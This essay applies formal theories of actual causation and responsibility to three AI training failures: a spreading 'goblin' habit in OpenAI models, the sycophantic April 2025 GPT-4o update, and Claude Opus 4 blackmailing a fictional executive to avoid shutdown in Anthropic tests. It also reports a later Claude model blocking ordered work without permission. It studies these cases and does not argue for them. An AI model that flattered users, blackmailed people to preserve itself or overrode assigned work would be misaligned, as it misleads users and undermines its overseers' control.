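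The researchers also found that earlier training affects how far the habit spreads, so rewarding a playful persona may not raise goblin mentions mainly under that persona, as the evidence above would suggest. When they first taught a model the goblin habit under its default prompt and then trained it again under a different one, the average gap shrank from 63.5 points to 4.8, and the second round of training raised the habit about equally under all prompts. If large models behave similarly, further goblin training will spread more widely across prompts in a model that already mentions goblins occasionally by default. They may not, because these were small models imitating written examples, whereas OpenAI's reward worked through reinforcement learning.

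### A loop that has to be unrolled

GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the cause. When the company searched the model's supervised fine-tuning data (example answers that a model learns to imitate), it found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". OpenAI attributes the tic's growth to a feedback loop. The reward favours a playful style, and some playful answers contain the tic. The model then produces the tic more often, developers use its outputs as fine-tuning examples, and training on those makes the tic still more frequent.

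As with the coding models, the outcome needs to be defined carefully. Here it is ChatGPT's habit of using goblins as metaphors. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a forum post written before OpenAI's explanation, quotes the model-comparison site Arena as confirming the pattern in its own traffic, where no instruction told GPT-5.5 to avoid creatures. But when the post's author asked GPT-5.5 ten times for a creature beginning with G, it answered "giraffe" every time, while the older GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" in five of ten attempts. The author took such results as evidence against an origin in reward training, though a habit of using goblins as metaphors need not show up in one-word answers.

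The Halpern–Pearl definition cannot take the loop as it stands. Halpern restricts it to models without feedback, in which no variable affects itself, even indirectly. The remedy is to give each generation of the model its own variables:

habit in the earlier model = reward in its training

creature words in GPT-5.5's data = habit in the earlier model

habit in GPT-5.5 = reward in GPT-5.5's training, or creature words in its data

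The causal circle is gone, because GPT-5.5 cannot affect the data that an earlier model wrote. Nobody has published a causal model of the episode, so these equations are extrapolated from OpenAI's account. They assume, for now, that the reward was still active and that either source alone was enough to produce the habit.

### One cause or two

On those assumptions, either the reward or the inherited examples alone would have taught GPT-5.5 the goblin habit, so neither was a but-for cause. Together they are a joint cause, like the two matches in the dry forest, and each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) attributes to Halpern a reading on which part of a cause counts as a cause. On that reading, both the reward and the examples caused the habit.

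The verdict on the original reward depends on whether the analyst represents it with one variable or two, even though the training is the same. The equations above use separate variables for the reward in the earlier model's training and the reward in GPT-5.5's training. Switching off the earlier reward would have kept the data clean, but the later one would still have produced the habit, so each again has a degree of 1/2. If the analyst instead uses a single variable, "OpenAI rewards creature words", that determines both rewards, switching it off removes the active reward and the contaminated data together, and the habit disappears. The single variable is therefore a but-for cause with a degree of 1.

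Dividing the sources more finely lowers each one's degree of responsibility further. OpenAI mentions that rewarded outputs can also end up in preference data, which records which of two answers is better. If the preference data was a third source, and was also enough by itself to produce the habit, then each of the three has a degree of 1/3.

It is reasonable to use a single variable when one change could have switched off everything it stands for. If OpenAI had never designed the Nerdy reward, or had noticed that it favored creatures before first using it, neither route would have opened. A single variable therefore suits the question in the title of OpenAI's post, which is where the goblins came from. Once GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data had been assembled, however, no single change could close both routes. Turning off the reward and filtering the data were now separate jobs, perhaps for separate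 teams, and a developer deciding between them needs separate variables. A share of responsibility calculated for one question can mislead when applied to the other. For example, a developer might tell the team in charge of the reward that it was "only half responsible" for a habit that would never have existed without the reward.

### Did one route make the other idle?

Developers usually fine-tune a model on examples before they start reinforcement learning, so the inherited examples could have given GPT-5.5 the whole habit before the reward had any influence. This would be preemption, with the data in the position of Suzy's stone and the reward in that of Billy's. The data would then be a cause, with a degree of responsibility of 1/2, and the reward in GPT-5.5's training would not be a cause.

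OpenAI could check this by counting creature words in the model's outputs after fine-tuning and again after reinforcement learning. It seems unlikely that the reward had no effect. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already produces, so if the model already mentioned goblins often after fine-tuning, there would have been more mentions to reinforce. The two routes may well have amplified each other.

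A further difficulty arises when the sources contribute amounts. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) gives an example in which Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a whole one. Under the 2015 definition, whether Jane's dose is part of a cause of Bob's death depends on what Julie could have done instead. It is not part of a cause if Julie could have given him nothing, but it is if her only alternative was to give half a dose.

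The same thing can happen with the goblins. Suppose that the reward was strong enough to produce the habit alone and that the data supplied half the push required. Compared with no reward, the reward was a but-for cause and the data was not part of any cause. Now suppose that the only alternative is a reward of half the strength. Halving the reward would not have prevented the habit, because the data would have made up the difference, but halving it and cleaning the data would have. The data is now part of a cause. The verdict on the data therefore depends on which change to the reward is considered.

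Dyrkolbotn sees no good reason for this dependence, and proposes that a theory should treat a possible cause as preempted only if there is independent evidence that it was. This is a sensible presumption for developers, because filtering a source unnecessarily does less harm than leaving a real cause in place for the next model.

The table sets out what would follow from five possible histories of GPT-5.5, using the 2015 definition and its formula for degrees.

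| What happened in GPT-5.5's training | Reward in that training | Inherited data | What would have prevented the habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward was inactive and the data was enough | Not a cause | 1 | Filtering the data |
| Both were active and either was enough | 1/2 | 1/2 | Only both changes together |
| Both were active and both were needed | 1 | 1 | Either change |
| The data acted first and left the reward idle | Not a cause | 1/2 | Only both changes together |
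| The reward was enough and the data too weak alone | 1 | Not a cause | Removing the reward |

OpenAI's post-mortem does not settle which row is correct. It says that GPT-5.5's training began too early to include the fixes, but not whether that training used the Nerdy reward, even though the model would never offer the Nerdy personality. It also does not give the share of fine-tuning examples that contained creature words, or how many of those examples came from models trained on the reward. Some presumably used the words legitimately, as most of the examples mentioning frogs did. The habit may also have had other sources, since OpenAI describes the Nerdy training as one of many small incentives that shape a model.

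The verdict on the original decision is the same in all five rows. If OpenAI had never rewarded creature words, GPT-5.5 would not have had the habit, provided that the words in its data came from rewarded outputs and that nothing else was enough to produce them. OpenAI can therefore be fairly confident about where the goblins came from, even though the part each route played in GPT-5.5 remains unknown.

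### Removing the source after the habit has spread

If OpenAI had made sure the reward was off during GPT-5.5's training but had not filtered the data, the model would still have had the habit in three of the five rows. Removing the original cause of a habit does not remove the habit if it has acquired a second source. GPT-5.5 does not demonstrate this, because OpenAI had not yet identified the reward when training began. But the conclusion depends only on the assumption that the inherited examples were enough to teach the habit, which is plausible because fine-tuning on examples is a standard way to teach a model a style. Both removing the reward and filtering the data, as OpenAI did, would have prevented the habit in every row.

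For GPT-5.5, OpenAI relied on an instruction in Codex never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. This blocks the words at the last step without changing the trained model. OpenAI also published a command for starting Codex without the instruction, so that users could bring back the references to creatures.

OpenAI could filter the data for this habit because it consisted of particular words, though the search had to be extended from goblins and gremlins to a family of creatures. *The goblins are the paperclips*, a commentary on the case, argues that most such habits will not consist of a noun that anyone can search for. Its examples include a bias towards certain formatting and a gradual change in how often a model uses its tools. To remove such a habit from the data, developers would need a record of which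 model wrote each training example and which rewards had shaped that model.

Zhao and colleagues tried to stop the habit from spreading instead of removing its source. While training a model under one prompt, they penalized any departure from its original behaviour under the default prompt. In one of their models, this cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose from 56.0% to 61.0%. A penalty like this might have confined the goblins to Nerdy users if OpenAI had applied it from the beginning. If the model had already learned the habit from inherited examples, the penalty would have helped to preserve the goblins, because they would have been part of the original behaviour.

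## The flattering GPT-4o update: several changes that failed together

OpenAI traced the goblins to a single reward, but it blamed an earlier failure on several changes combined. In April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, an update made one of its models, GPT-4o, sycophantic. The model tried to please users at the expense of honest or sensible answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In a shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

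OpenAI tests many small adjustments to training separately and then combines them in one model. The April update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. The company believes the changes jointly weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, which probably amplified the shift. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

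### What the tests and the rollback showed

The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. It judged such user trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had also trained the model to earn good ratings. If users rewarded flattery, then flattery would have looked like an improvement in the trial.

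The same gap in testing casts doubt on whether each change was harmless on its own. Evaluations that missed the flattery in the finished update would probably also have missed it in a model with only one of the changes. The feedback reward could have "looked beneficial" and still been enough to make the model flatter people.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. If the extra flattery disappeared with the update, then the update was a but-for cause of it. But the rollback reversed every change at once, so it can't isolate the effect of any one of them. Three changes that can each be present or absent give eight possible models, and the rollback compares only the model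 with all three changes and the model with none. OpenAI's account does not report a sycophancy measurement for any of the other six.

### Weakening what held flattery back

If the primary reward was preventing flattery and the new changes weakened that reward, the update is a case of double prevention, in which one event stops a second from preventing a third. Philosophers disagree about whether the first event is a cause of the third.

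In *Two Concepts of Causation*, Hall describes an imaginary war in which Suzy flies a bomber to a target with Billy as her escort. Hundreds of miles away from her, Billy shoots down an enemy pilot who would otherwise have shot her down. Suzy notices nothing and bombs the target. The bombing depended on Billy's shot, but nothing passed from his gun to her plane or her bombs, and Hall found that people's intuitions about whether Billy was a cause varied a lot.

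Hall's solution is that "cause" covers two relations. One is dependence, the but-for relation between separate events. The other is production, in which one event helps bring about another through a continuous chain of intermediate events. Billy's shot is a case of dependence without production. Suzy's throw in the bottle story is the reverse, because her stone broke the bottle but the bottle would have broken anyway.

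Counterfactual theories, including the Halpern–Pearl definition, count the weakening of the primary reward as a cause if the flattery would not have happened without it. A theory that recognizes only production would say that the weakening merely allowed the flattery, and would look for whatever was pushing the model towards it. The feedback reward may have done both. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, users' ratings score the flattering one 2 points higher, and the ratings have a share w of the total weight. The honest answer's lead is then

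(1 − w) × 1 − w × 2 = 1 − 3w

With these invented numbers, the flattering answer scores higher than the honest one once w exceeds 1/3. At w = 0.4, the honest answer trails by 0.2. It would lead by 0.2 if the primary reward were restored to its full weight of 1, and by 0.6 if the primary reward stayed at 0.6 but the ratings were neutral. The weakened primary reward and the ratings' bias toward flattery are therefore both but-for causes, though only the bias produced any flattery.

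An experiment at Meta shows that adding a reward for users' approval can worsen a model's performance on other goals. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight given to a reward for "Love" reactions, a heart emoji that users can attach to an answer. That weight was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, while the weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, so helpfulness's share of the total weight fell from 70% to 64% and then 54%. Helpfulness scores also fell, more so at the higher Love weight, while safety scores fell by similar amounts in both versions trained with the Love reward. In a live test of those two versions, Love reactions rose by 9.7% and 28%, and the model's tone became more "bubbly". Too much weight on the reward could lead a model to repeatedly sign off with "Bye! Sending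 Love!"

Han and colleagues did not measure sycophancy, and they describe only one model for each weight. But they held everything else fixed, so they could attribute the differences to one reward, which OpenAI could not do from its rollback.

### Two kinds of repair

Production and dependence accounts of causation suggest different repairs. Someone looking for what produced the flattery would remove the thumbs ratings from training or correct their bias. Considering what the flattery depended on adds the option of strengthening the reward that opposed it.

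Hall argues that dependence is what matters for decisions. Suppose all you want is for your team to win. It will certainly win if you sit out and probably lose if you play. Playing is the only way you could help produce a win, but you should sit out. Likewise, a developer who wants the flattery to stop should choose a change that would stop it, even if the change leaves its source in place.

OpenAI later trained GPT-5 directly against flattery, scoring its answers for sycophancy and using the score as a reward (*GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). On a sycophancy test where lower is better, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early trials with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not show how much the new reward contributed.

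Production still matters for how long a repair will last. If developers strengthen the opposing reward but leave the source of the flattery in place, a later change that weakens this reward could bring the flattery back. Hall's distinction also separates two meanings of the question "Why did the model flatter people?" It can mean what led up to the flattery, or why the flattery happened despite something in place to prevent it. OpenAI's remark about the primary reward answers the second question.

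Skow (2023), in *Two Concepts of Double Prevention*, argues that double prevention is causation when it interrupts something already preventing an effect, but not when it blocks something that has not yet started to. For example, pulling a gun's trigger releases a catch that has been holding back a spring, and the gun fires. Pulling the trigger is plainly a cause of the firing, and Skow's explanation is that the catch was already preventing the spring from moving. An enemy pilot shot down on the way has not yet prevented anything, so shooting him down does not count as causing what he would have prevented.

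Skow's test gives different answers depending on whether the process in question is a single training run or the whole series of GPT-4o updates. OpenAI's phrase "had been holding sycophancy in check" makes the primary reward sound like the catch in the gun, and the reward did restrain flattery while OpenAI trained earlier versions. But each update involves a new round of training, and if the new signals were present from the start of this one, the primary reward never operated at full strength in it. Both answers are compatible with the same equations, so choosing between them doesn't affect which repairs would work.

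### A model with three changes

Nobody appears to have published a causal model of the update, so the following one is invented to show how the theories treat several changes that combine. Let each change count as 1 if the update includes it and 0 if not, and suppose that

flattery occurs if 2 × feedback + memory + data is at least 3

With all three changes, the total is 4. Leaving out feedback lowers it to 2 and removes the flattery, so feedback is a but-for cause, with a degree of responsibility of 1. Leaving out only memory or only data lowers the total to 3, and the flattery remains. Leaving out both lowers it to 2, so memory and data are a joint cause. Each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because the outcome changes only if one other variable changes with it.

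The degrees add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2, so here too they are not shares of the blame. Chockler and Halpern say "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for the measure.

They also suggest a version that weights causes by size. In their example, one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch that can bear 999, another dumps 100, and the porch collapses. The paper gives each person a degree of 1/2, but this seems to be a mistake, because removing either load would have saved the porch, so both degrees should be 1. The weighted formula divides a cause's weight by the total weight of that cause and the others that must change with it. Nothing else has to change here, so it also gives each person 1. The weighting works better for a porch that can bear less than 100 pounds, where either load is enough to cause the collapse and the weighted degrees are 0.9 and 0.1. The weights make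 no difference in the model of the update, where feedback still gets 2/2 = 1, and memory and data still get 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 each.

### Shares that add up

The Shapley value does divide a total. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) explains that economists originally designed it to divide a surplus fairly among the people who produced it together. Each participant gets the average of what they add across every order in which the participants could join.

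Three changes can join in six orders. In each, the change that brings the total to 3 gets the credit for the flattery:

| Order | Totals | Change that reaches 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback, memory, data | 2, 3, 4 | Memory |
| Feedback, data, memory | 2, 3, 4 | Data |
| Memory, feedback, data | 1, 3, 4 | Feedback |
| Data, feedback, memory | 1, 3, 4 | Feedback |
| Memory, data, feedback | 1, 2, 4 | Feedback |
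| Data, memory, feedback | 1, 2, 4 | Feedback |

Feedback gets 4/6, or 2/3, and the others get 1/6 each, which adds up to 1. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) cites a proof that this is the only method that satisfies three conditions. The shares must add up to the group's total, participants who contribute equally must get equal shares, and a participant who contributes more to every group in one scenario than in another must get more in the first. It follows that a participant who never adds anything gets 0, a property that *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses to ensure that uninvolved agents get no responsibility.

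*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) points out that the degree of responsibility is meant to be comparable across models, while the Shapley value compares participants within one model. Chockler and Halpern mention the Shapley value as a way to distinguish a 1–0 vote from a 100–99 vote. Each winning voter has a degree of responsibility of 1 in both votes. If the 99 opposing votes are taken as given, the Shapley value is 1 for the lone voter but 1/100 for each of the hundred winning voters.

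Shapley shares are a poor guide to repairs, however, because they do not measure how much removing a change would reduce the flattery. Memory has a share of 1/6, but removing it alone would change nothing. Removing feedback would end the flattery, although its share is only 2/3.

Like degrees of responsibility, the shares depend on how the analyst divides up the changes. Suppose the analyst splits feedback into two variables, thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, each with a weight of 1. Each of the four equally weighted changes now has a Shapley share of 1/4, so feedback's combined share falls from 2/3 to 1/2. Neither kind of feedback is a but-for cause any more, because removing one still leaves a total of 3.

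### Why one record is not enough

All these figures come from an equation that we can't determine from the incident. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Of Errors and Echoes*, show how serious this problem is with just two errors. They study AI agents that use software tools, and want to penalize the decisions responsible when a task goes wrong. Suppose an agent makes two errors and then fails. The record fits both a model in which either error was enough to cause the failure and a model in which both were needed. Correcting only one error would prevent the failure under the second model but not the first, so each error's degree of responsibility would be 1/2 under the first model and 1 under the second.

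Diao and colleagues therefore divide the penalty for a shared consequence equally, and call this a neutral convention. The Shapley value also gives each error 1/2 under both models, which supports the convention. But the record also fits a third model, in which only the first error mattered and should receive the whole penalty.

Three changes allow more possibilities. All the models in this table predict flattery when all three changes are present and no flattery when all three are absent, so they fit both the April release and the rollback. The figures are for feedback, memory and data, in that order.

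| What produced the flattery | Degrees of responsibility | Shapley shares | Smallest repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback alone | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | Remove feedback |
| Feedback with either of the others | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | Remove feedback |
| Any two changes | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Remove any two |
| Only all three together | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Remove any one |
| Any one change | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Remove all three |

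The last three rows have the same Shapley shares, although the repairs range from removing one change to removing all of them. A more detailed log might make some rows more plausible, for instance by showing how often the thumbs reward gave a high score to a flattering answer that the primary reward had scored low, but it could not show what training would have produced without the thumbs reward.

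Three more models would distinguish these five possibilities, barring chance variation between training runs. They are the update without the feedback change, the update without memory, and the old version with only the feedback change. OpenAI may already have had the third, since it tested its adjustments separately before combining them. If it kept that model, it could have measured the model's sycophancy without further training.

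## Blackmail by Claude in test scenarios: when the cause is something left out of training

Anthropic blamed Claude's blackmail mainly on something missing from training, whereas OpenAI blamed the flattery on changes it had put into an update. In a 2025 test, Claude Opus 4 monitored email at a fictional company and learned that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), the model blackmailed him in 96% of runs. Fortune (2025) gives the same rate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta. The test was deliberately contrived, and Anthropic says it has not seen the behaviour in actual use.

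Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Anthropic's safety training might have accidentally rewarded this kind of behavior. Training in other skills might have generalized badly. Or the safety training might have had gaps, so that the model never learned how to behave in this situation and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, the first stage, when a model learns to predict a vast amount of text.

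The researchers attribute the blackmail to gaps in Claude 4's safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of chat conversations without tool use, which had been enough for models that people mostly chatted with but not for a model acting as an agent. They suggest that Claude took the test prompt for the opening of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do.

### What reduced the misbehaviour

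Many of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved less often than Opus 4. Kutasov and colleagues generated scenarios much like the tests and trained the model on about 10,000 responses that resisted the temptation to misbehave. The misbehaviour rate, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on responses that also reasoned about ethics lowered it to about 3%. If these rates are typical of what each dataset produces, the lower limit used for the coding models applies, and the absence of responses with ethical reasoning was a but-for cause of at least (22 − 3)/22, or 86%, of the misbehaviour. For the absence of plain refusals, the lower limit is only 32%.

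The researchers then tried data less like the tests. In their "difficult advice" conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice. Training on these conversations produced the same improvement with about 1/28 as much text, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave. Without that rewriting, the misalignment rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

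The researchers also tried to change what a model expected of AIs in general. They trained it on documents about the constitution and on stories, not specifically about blackmail, in which AIs behave well, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate test, Sonnet 4 was much more likely to misbehave when the AI in the sabotage scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues infer that safety training had improved the character called Claude more than it had improved the model's picture of AIs generally.

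All this fits the idea that something was missing from training, but it is less clear what that was. Training on refusals by an AI agent in near-copies of the tests helped least, though it would seem to fill the gap most directly. The difficult-advice conversations worked very well, even though they contained no tools and no dilemma for the AI itself. To test the lack of tools more directly, the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to ordinary chat training, and the model's behaviour improved somewhat faster. Claude 4 may have lacked ethical reasoning as much as experience of acting as an agent.

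### What the improvement during reinforcement learning rules out

To test the other two explanations, Kutasov and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to four versions of a smaller model. Even the baseline version, which had not been trained on the constitutional documents, behaved better as this training went on. The researchers conclude that neither misdirected rewards nor bad generalization from other training was the source of the problem.

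That is more than the experiment can show. The reinforcement learning used only environments that targeted harmlessness, which the researchers chose as the most likely to reduce misbehaviour. The result is good evidence that those environments did not reward blackmail, but it is little evidence about training in coding and other skills, which this run left out. If harmlessness training lowered the blackmail rate by 10 points and skills training raised it by 30, the experiment would show only the fall. MacDiarmid and colleagues' work on coding tests shows that bad generalization of this kind can happen, so ruling it out for Claude 4 would require comparing runs with and without the skills training.

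Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that a scaled-down version of the post-training (the training after pretraining) reduced misbehaviour only slightly and soon stopped helping. In a post on X, quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company said that post-training had made the behaviour neither worse nor better. One would expect little or no effect if safety training hardly covered the situation.

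One result suggests that the rewards were also partly flawed. Kutasov and colleagues tried selecting training responses with the preference model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning from human feedback. This worked even less well than the selection that had cut misbehaviour to 15%. They believe the preference model was a poor judge of proper behaviour in these scenarios. The flaw probably did little harm in Claude 4's training, where the preference model would rarely have scored an agent facing such a choice. But if Anthropic had filled the gap with agentic scenarios and let the same preference model score them, the blackmail might have continued, so whether the gap was a but-for cause depends on what would have filled it.

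### A remedy need not undo the cause

Good stories can stop a model from blackmailing people even if bad stories never caused the blackmail, just as aspirin relieves headaches that weren't caused by a lack of aspirin. This matters because the post on X specifically attributed the behaviour to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

Lermen (2026), in *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition*, objects that the research does not support such a specific claim. ("Hyperstition" here is the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps bring it about.) Lermen offers two other explanations that fit the same results. The model might have drawn on stories of humans blackmailing humans, casting itself as the disgruntled employee and responding to a plot full of clues that only make sense if someone uses them. Or reinforcement learning might have given it a weak drive for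 power. In either case, many positive stories could have overwhelmed the tendency to blackmail.

A commenter on the post replied that why Claude blackmailed and how to stop it are separate questions. Stories about evil AI could be the cause even if the best repair is something else, such as the difficult-advice conversations. The commenter also thought the success of the positive stories was some evidence about the cause, because it showed that the kind of expectations a model forms in pretraining still affect its behaviour after later training. That seems right, but it supports only the general claim that pretraining mattered, and does not favour stories about evil AI over stories about human blackmail as the cause.

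Anthropic had much better evidence about the source of a stranger habit in the same model. Its 2025 system card, a report on the model's testing, describes an early version of Claude Opus 4 that sometimes referred to Jones Foods, a fictional chicken company. Anthropic had invented the company's role in Claude's training for a research paper, and about 150,000 transcripts from that research had ended up in the pretraining data. The source of the name was almost unmistakable, whereas a blackmail letter could have come from many kinds of story. Anthropic largely eliminated the habit without removing the transcripts, by training the model to answer prompts from the paper as an earlier, unaffected model would have.

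### Taking out the suspected text

A more direct test of the claim about evil AI is to retrain without the text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did nearly this in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They then asked each model 4,174 questions, each presenting a scenario with an aligned and a misaligned choice. One set of questions came from articles and similar sources on AI safety, and the other from textbooks.

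| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

By the same lower limit as before, the discussion of AI was a but-for cause of at least 31% of the ordinary model's misaligned answers to the article questions and 45% of those to the textbook questions. But a model trained on almost no text about AI still made many misaligned choices, so such text is not their only source.

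The last row shows that adding documents about aligned AIs, which made up about 1% of the training text, worked far better than removing the suspected cause, even though it left all the ordinary discussion of AI in place. Anyone who used this remedy's success to estimate the size of the cause would have badly overestimated it.

The filter also removed too much to test the claim in Anthropic's post, which is about portrayals of AI as evil. It flagged over 9% of the pretraining data, including general discussion of AI as well as hostile portrayals of intelligent machines. The experiment therefore compared text that includes AI with text that doesn't. A closer test would remove only the hostile portrayals.

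The result also can't be applied directly to a finished product like Claude. After Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same post-training, the one trained on extra documents about misaligned AIs did better than the one trained on ordinary text. They suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may have made that behaviour easier for later training to correct. When they added such documents only late in pretraining, some of the harm lasted. The same text can apparently make a finished model worse or better, depending on when it is added to training. The models were also small and answered single questions, and pretraining was too expensive to repeat each condition with several seeds.

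### Too many omissions

In the aspirin example, the but-for test does count the lack of aspirin as a cause, because the headache would have gone if the patient had taken one. By the same test, everything Anthropic left out of training that would have prevented the blackmail is also a cause. Kutasov and colleagues' experiments provide several examples, including the difficult-advice conversations, the constitutional documents and the refusals with ethical reasons. There must be countless other datasets that nobody has written that would also have worked.

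Saying "there was a gap in the safety training" is therefore close to trivial if it means only that some further training would have prevented the failure, since that is true of almost any failure. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report new failures in models from six developers. In one simulation, a research agent objects to an experiment it has been ordered to run. Claude Opus 4.6, which comes from a line of models that no longer blackmail anyone in the original test, blocked or altered the work without permission in 13 of 20 runs, though it told the team. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce such failures, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use. Calling this behavior another gap adds to the explanation only if one also specifies what the training should have contained.

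Philosophers know the problem from a story about flowers. A homeowner goes on holiday, the weather is hot, the neighbour does not water the flowers, and they die. They would have lived if the neighbour had watered them, but they would also have lived if any other neighbour had. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, distinguish four positions in the literature:

- Beebee and Moore deny that omissions are causes at all, so only the heat killed the flowers.
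- Lewis and Schaffer count omissions as genuine causes.
- Dowe and Hall give them a secondary kind of causal status.
- McGrath holds that it depends on whether the neighbour was supposed to water the flowers.

Everyone in this dispute accepts the equation that the flowers die if it is hot and nobody waters them, so the disagreement must come from something else.

### Ranking causes by how normal things would have been

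Halpern and Hitchcock locate it in judgements about what is normal. They add a ranking of possible situations, from more to less normal, to the structural equations. "Normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen according to a moral rule, a law, a company policy or the way a machine is supposed to work. The ranking may be incomplete, since some situations cannot be compared.

In the graded version of the Halpern–Pearl definition, a witness is an altered situation in which the outcome no longer occurs, and it counts only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. If several causes remain, the one with the most normal witness is the best candidate for "the" cause. For example, a fire started by a lit match also depends on oxygen. But a room without oxygen is much less normal than the actual room, so the definition treats oxygen as a background condition. Oxygen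 would count as a cause in a laboratory chamber that normally contains none.

Experiments on how people pick out causes support the approach. Halpern and Hitchcock describe one by Knobe and Fraser, in which a receptionist keeps pens that administrative assistants may take but professors may not. A professor and an assistant each take one, leaving the receptionist without a pen to write down an important message. The problem depended equally on both. On a scale from −3 to 3, people's agreement that the professor caused it averaged 2.2, but they tended to disagree that the assistant did. Sytsma, Livengood and Rose repeated the study on a scale from 1 to 7 and found a smaller difference, with averages of 4.05 for the professor and 2.51 for the assistant. In a version where professors were also allowed to take pens, the professor's rating fell to 3.0 and the assistant's rose to 3.53, although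 nothing about the assistant had changed.

### The gap or the science fiction

Nobody appears to have applied graded causation to the blackmail case, so what follows is an extrapolation. Assume, for the sake of argument, that Anthropic is right about both the stories and the gap:

blackmail = hostile AI stories in pretraining and no safety training for agents

This equation has the same form as the one for the flowers, with the stories in place of the heat and the missing training in place of the missing water. The stories and the missing training are both but-for causes, each with a degree of responsibility of 1. To rank them, the analyst has to decide what counts as normal training.

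| What the analyst treats as normal | The stories | The gap |
|---|---|---|
| The absence of anything, whether stories or safety examples | A cause | Not a cause |
| Unfiltered web text, and safety training for every intended use | Not a cause | A cause |
| Unfiltered web text, and safety training on chat alone | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Filtered web text, and safety training for every intended use | A cause | A cause |

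The first row corresponds to Beebee and Moore's view of the flowers and gives the same answer as the company's post on X. The second gives the same answer as the research and seems the most reasonable for a developer. Training on unfiltered web text was ordinary practice, and a company that offers a model as an agent ought to train it to behave well as one. In the last row, the ranking of the causes depends on which one departed further from normal training.

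The third row is awkward because it leaves the failure without a cause. An analyst can supply one by adding a variable for the test scenario, since an email system doesn't normally find both its own shutdown order and a means of preventing it. On this analysis, the contrived test caused the blackmail. The Next Web comes close to this view when it says the models "were, in other words, set up". The contrived scenario is a fair reason not to treat 96% as a forecast of what Claude would do in an office, but identifying it as the cause doesn't give a developer anything to fix in the model.

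### Who decides what is normal?

An obvious objection is that the developer's own standards determine what the developer is said to have caused. A company could clear itself of the omission just by regarding chat-only safety training as normal. The rates for other companies' models suggest that inadequate training for agents was common in 2025. If "normal" means "usual", a developer counts as causing less by neglecting something when more developers neglect it.

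Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a similar worry, which they credit to Livengood, that people could escape responsibility by acquiring a reputation for negligence. Suppose the neighbour had promised to water the flowers but is known to be unreliable. They suspect that the neighbour would be no less morally to blame, but that people would attribute some of the causation to the homeowner for choosing such a neighbour. They leave the right ranking to further study.

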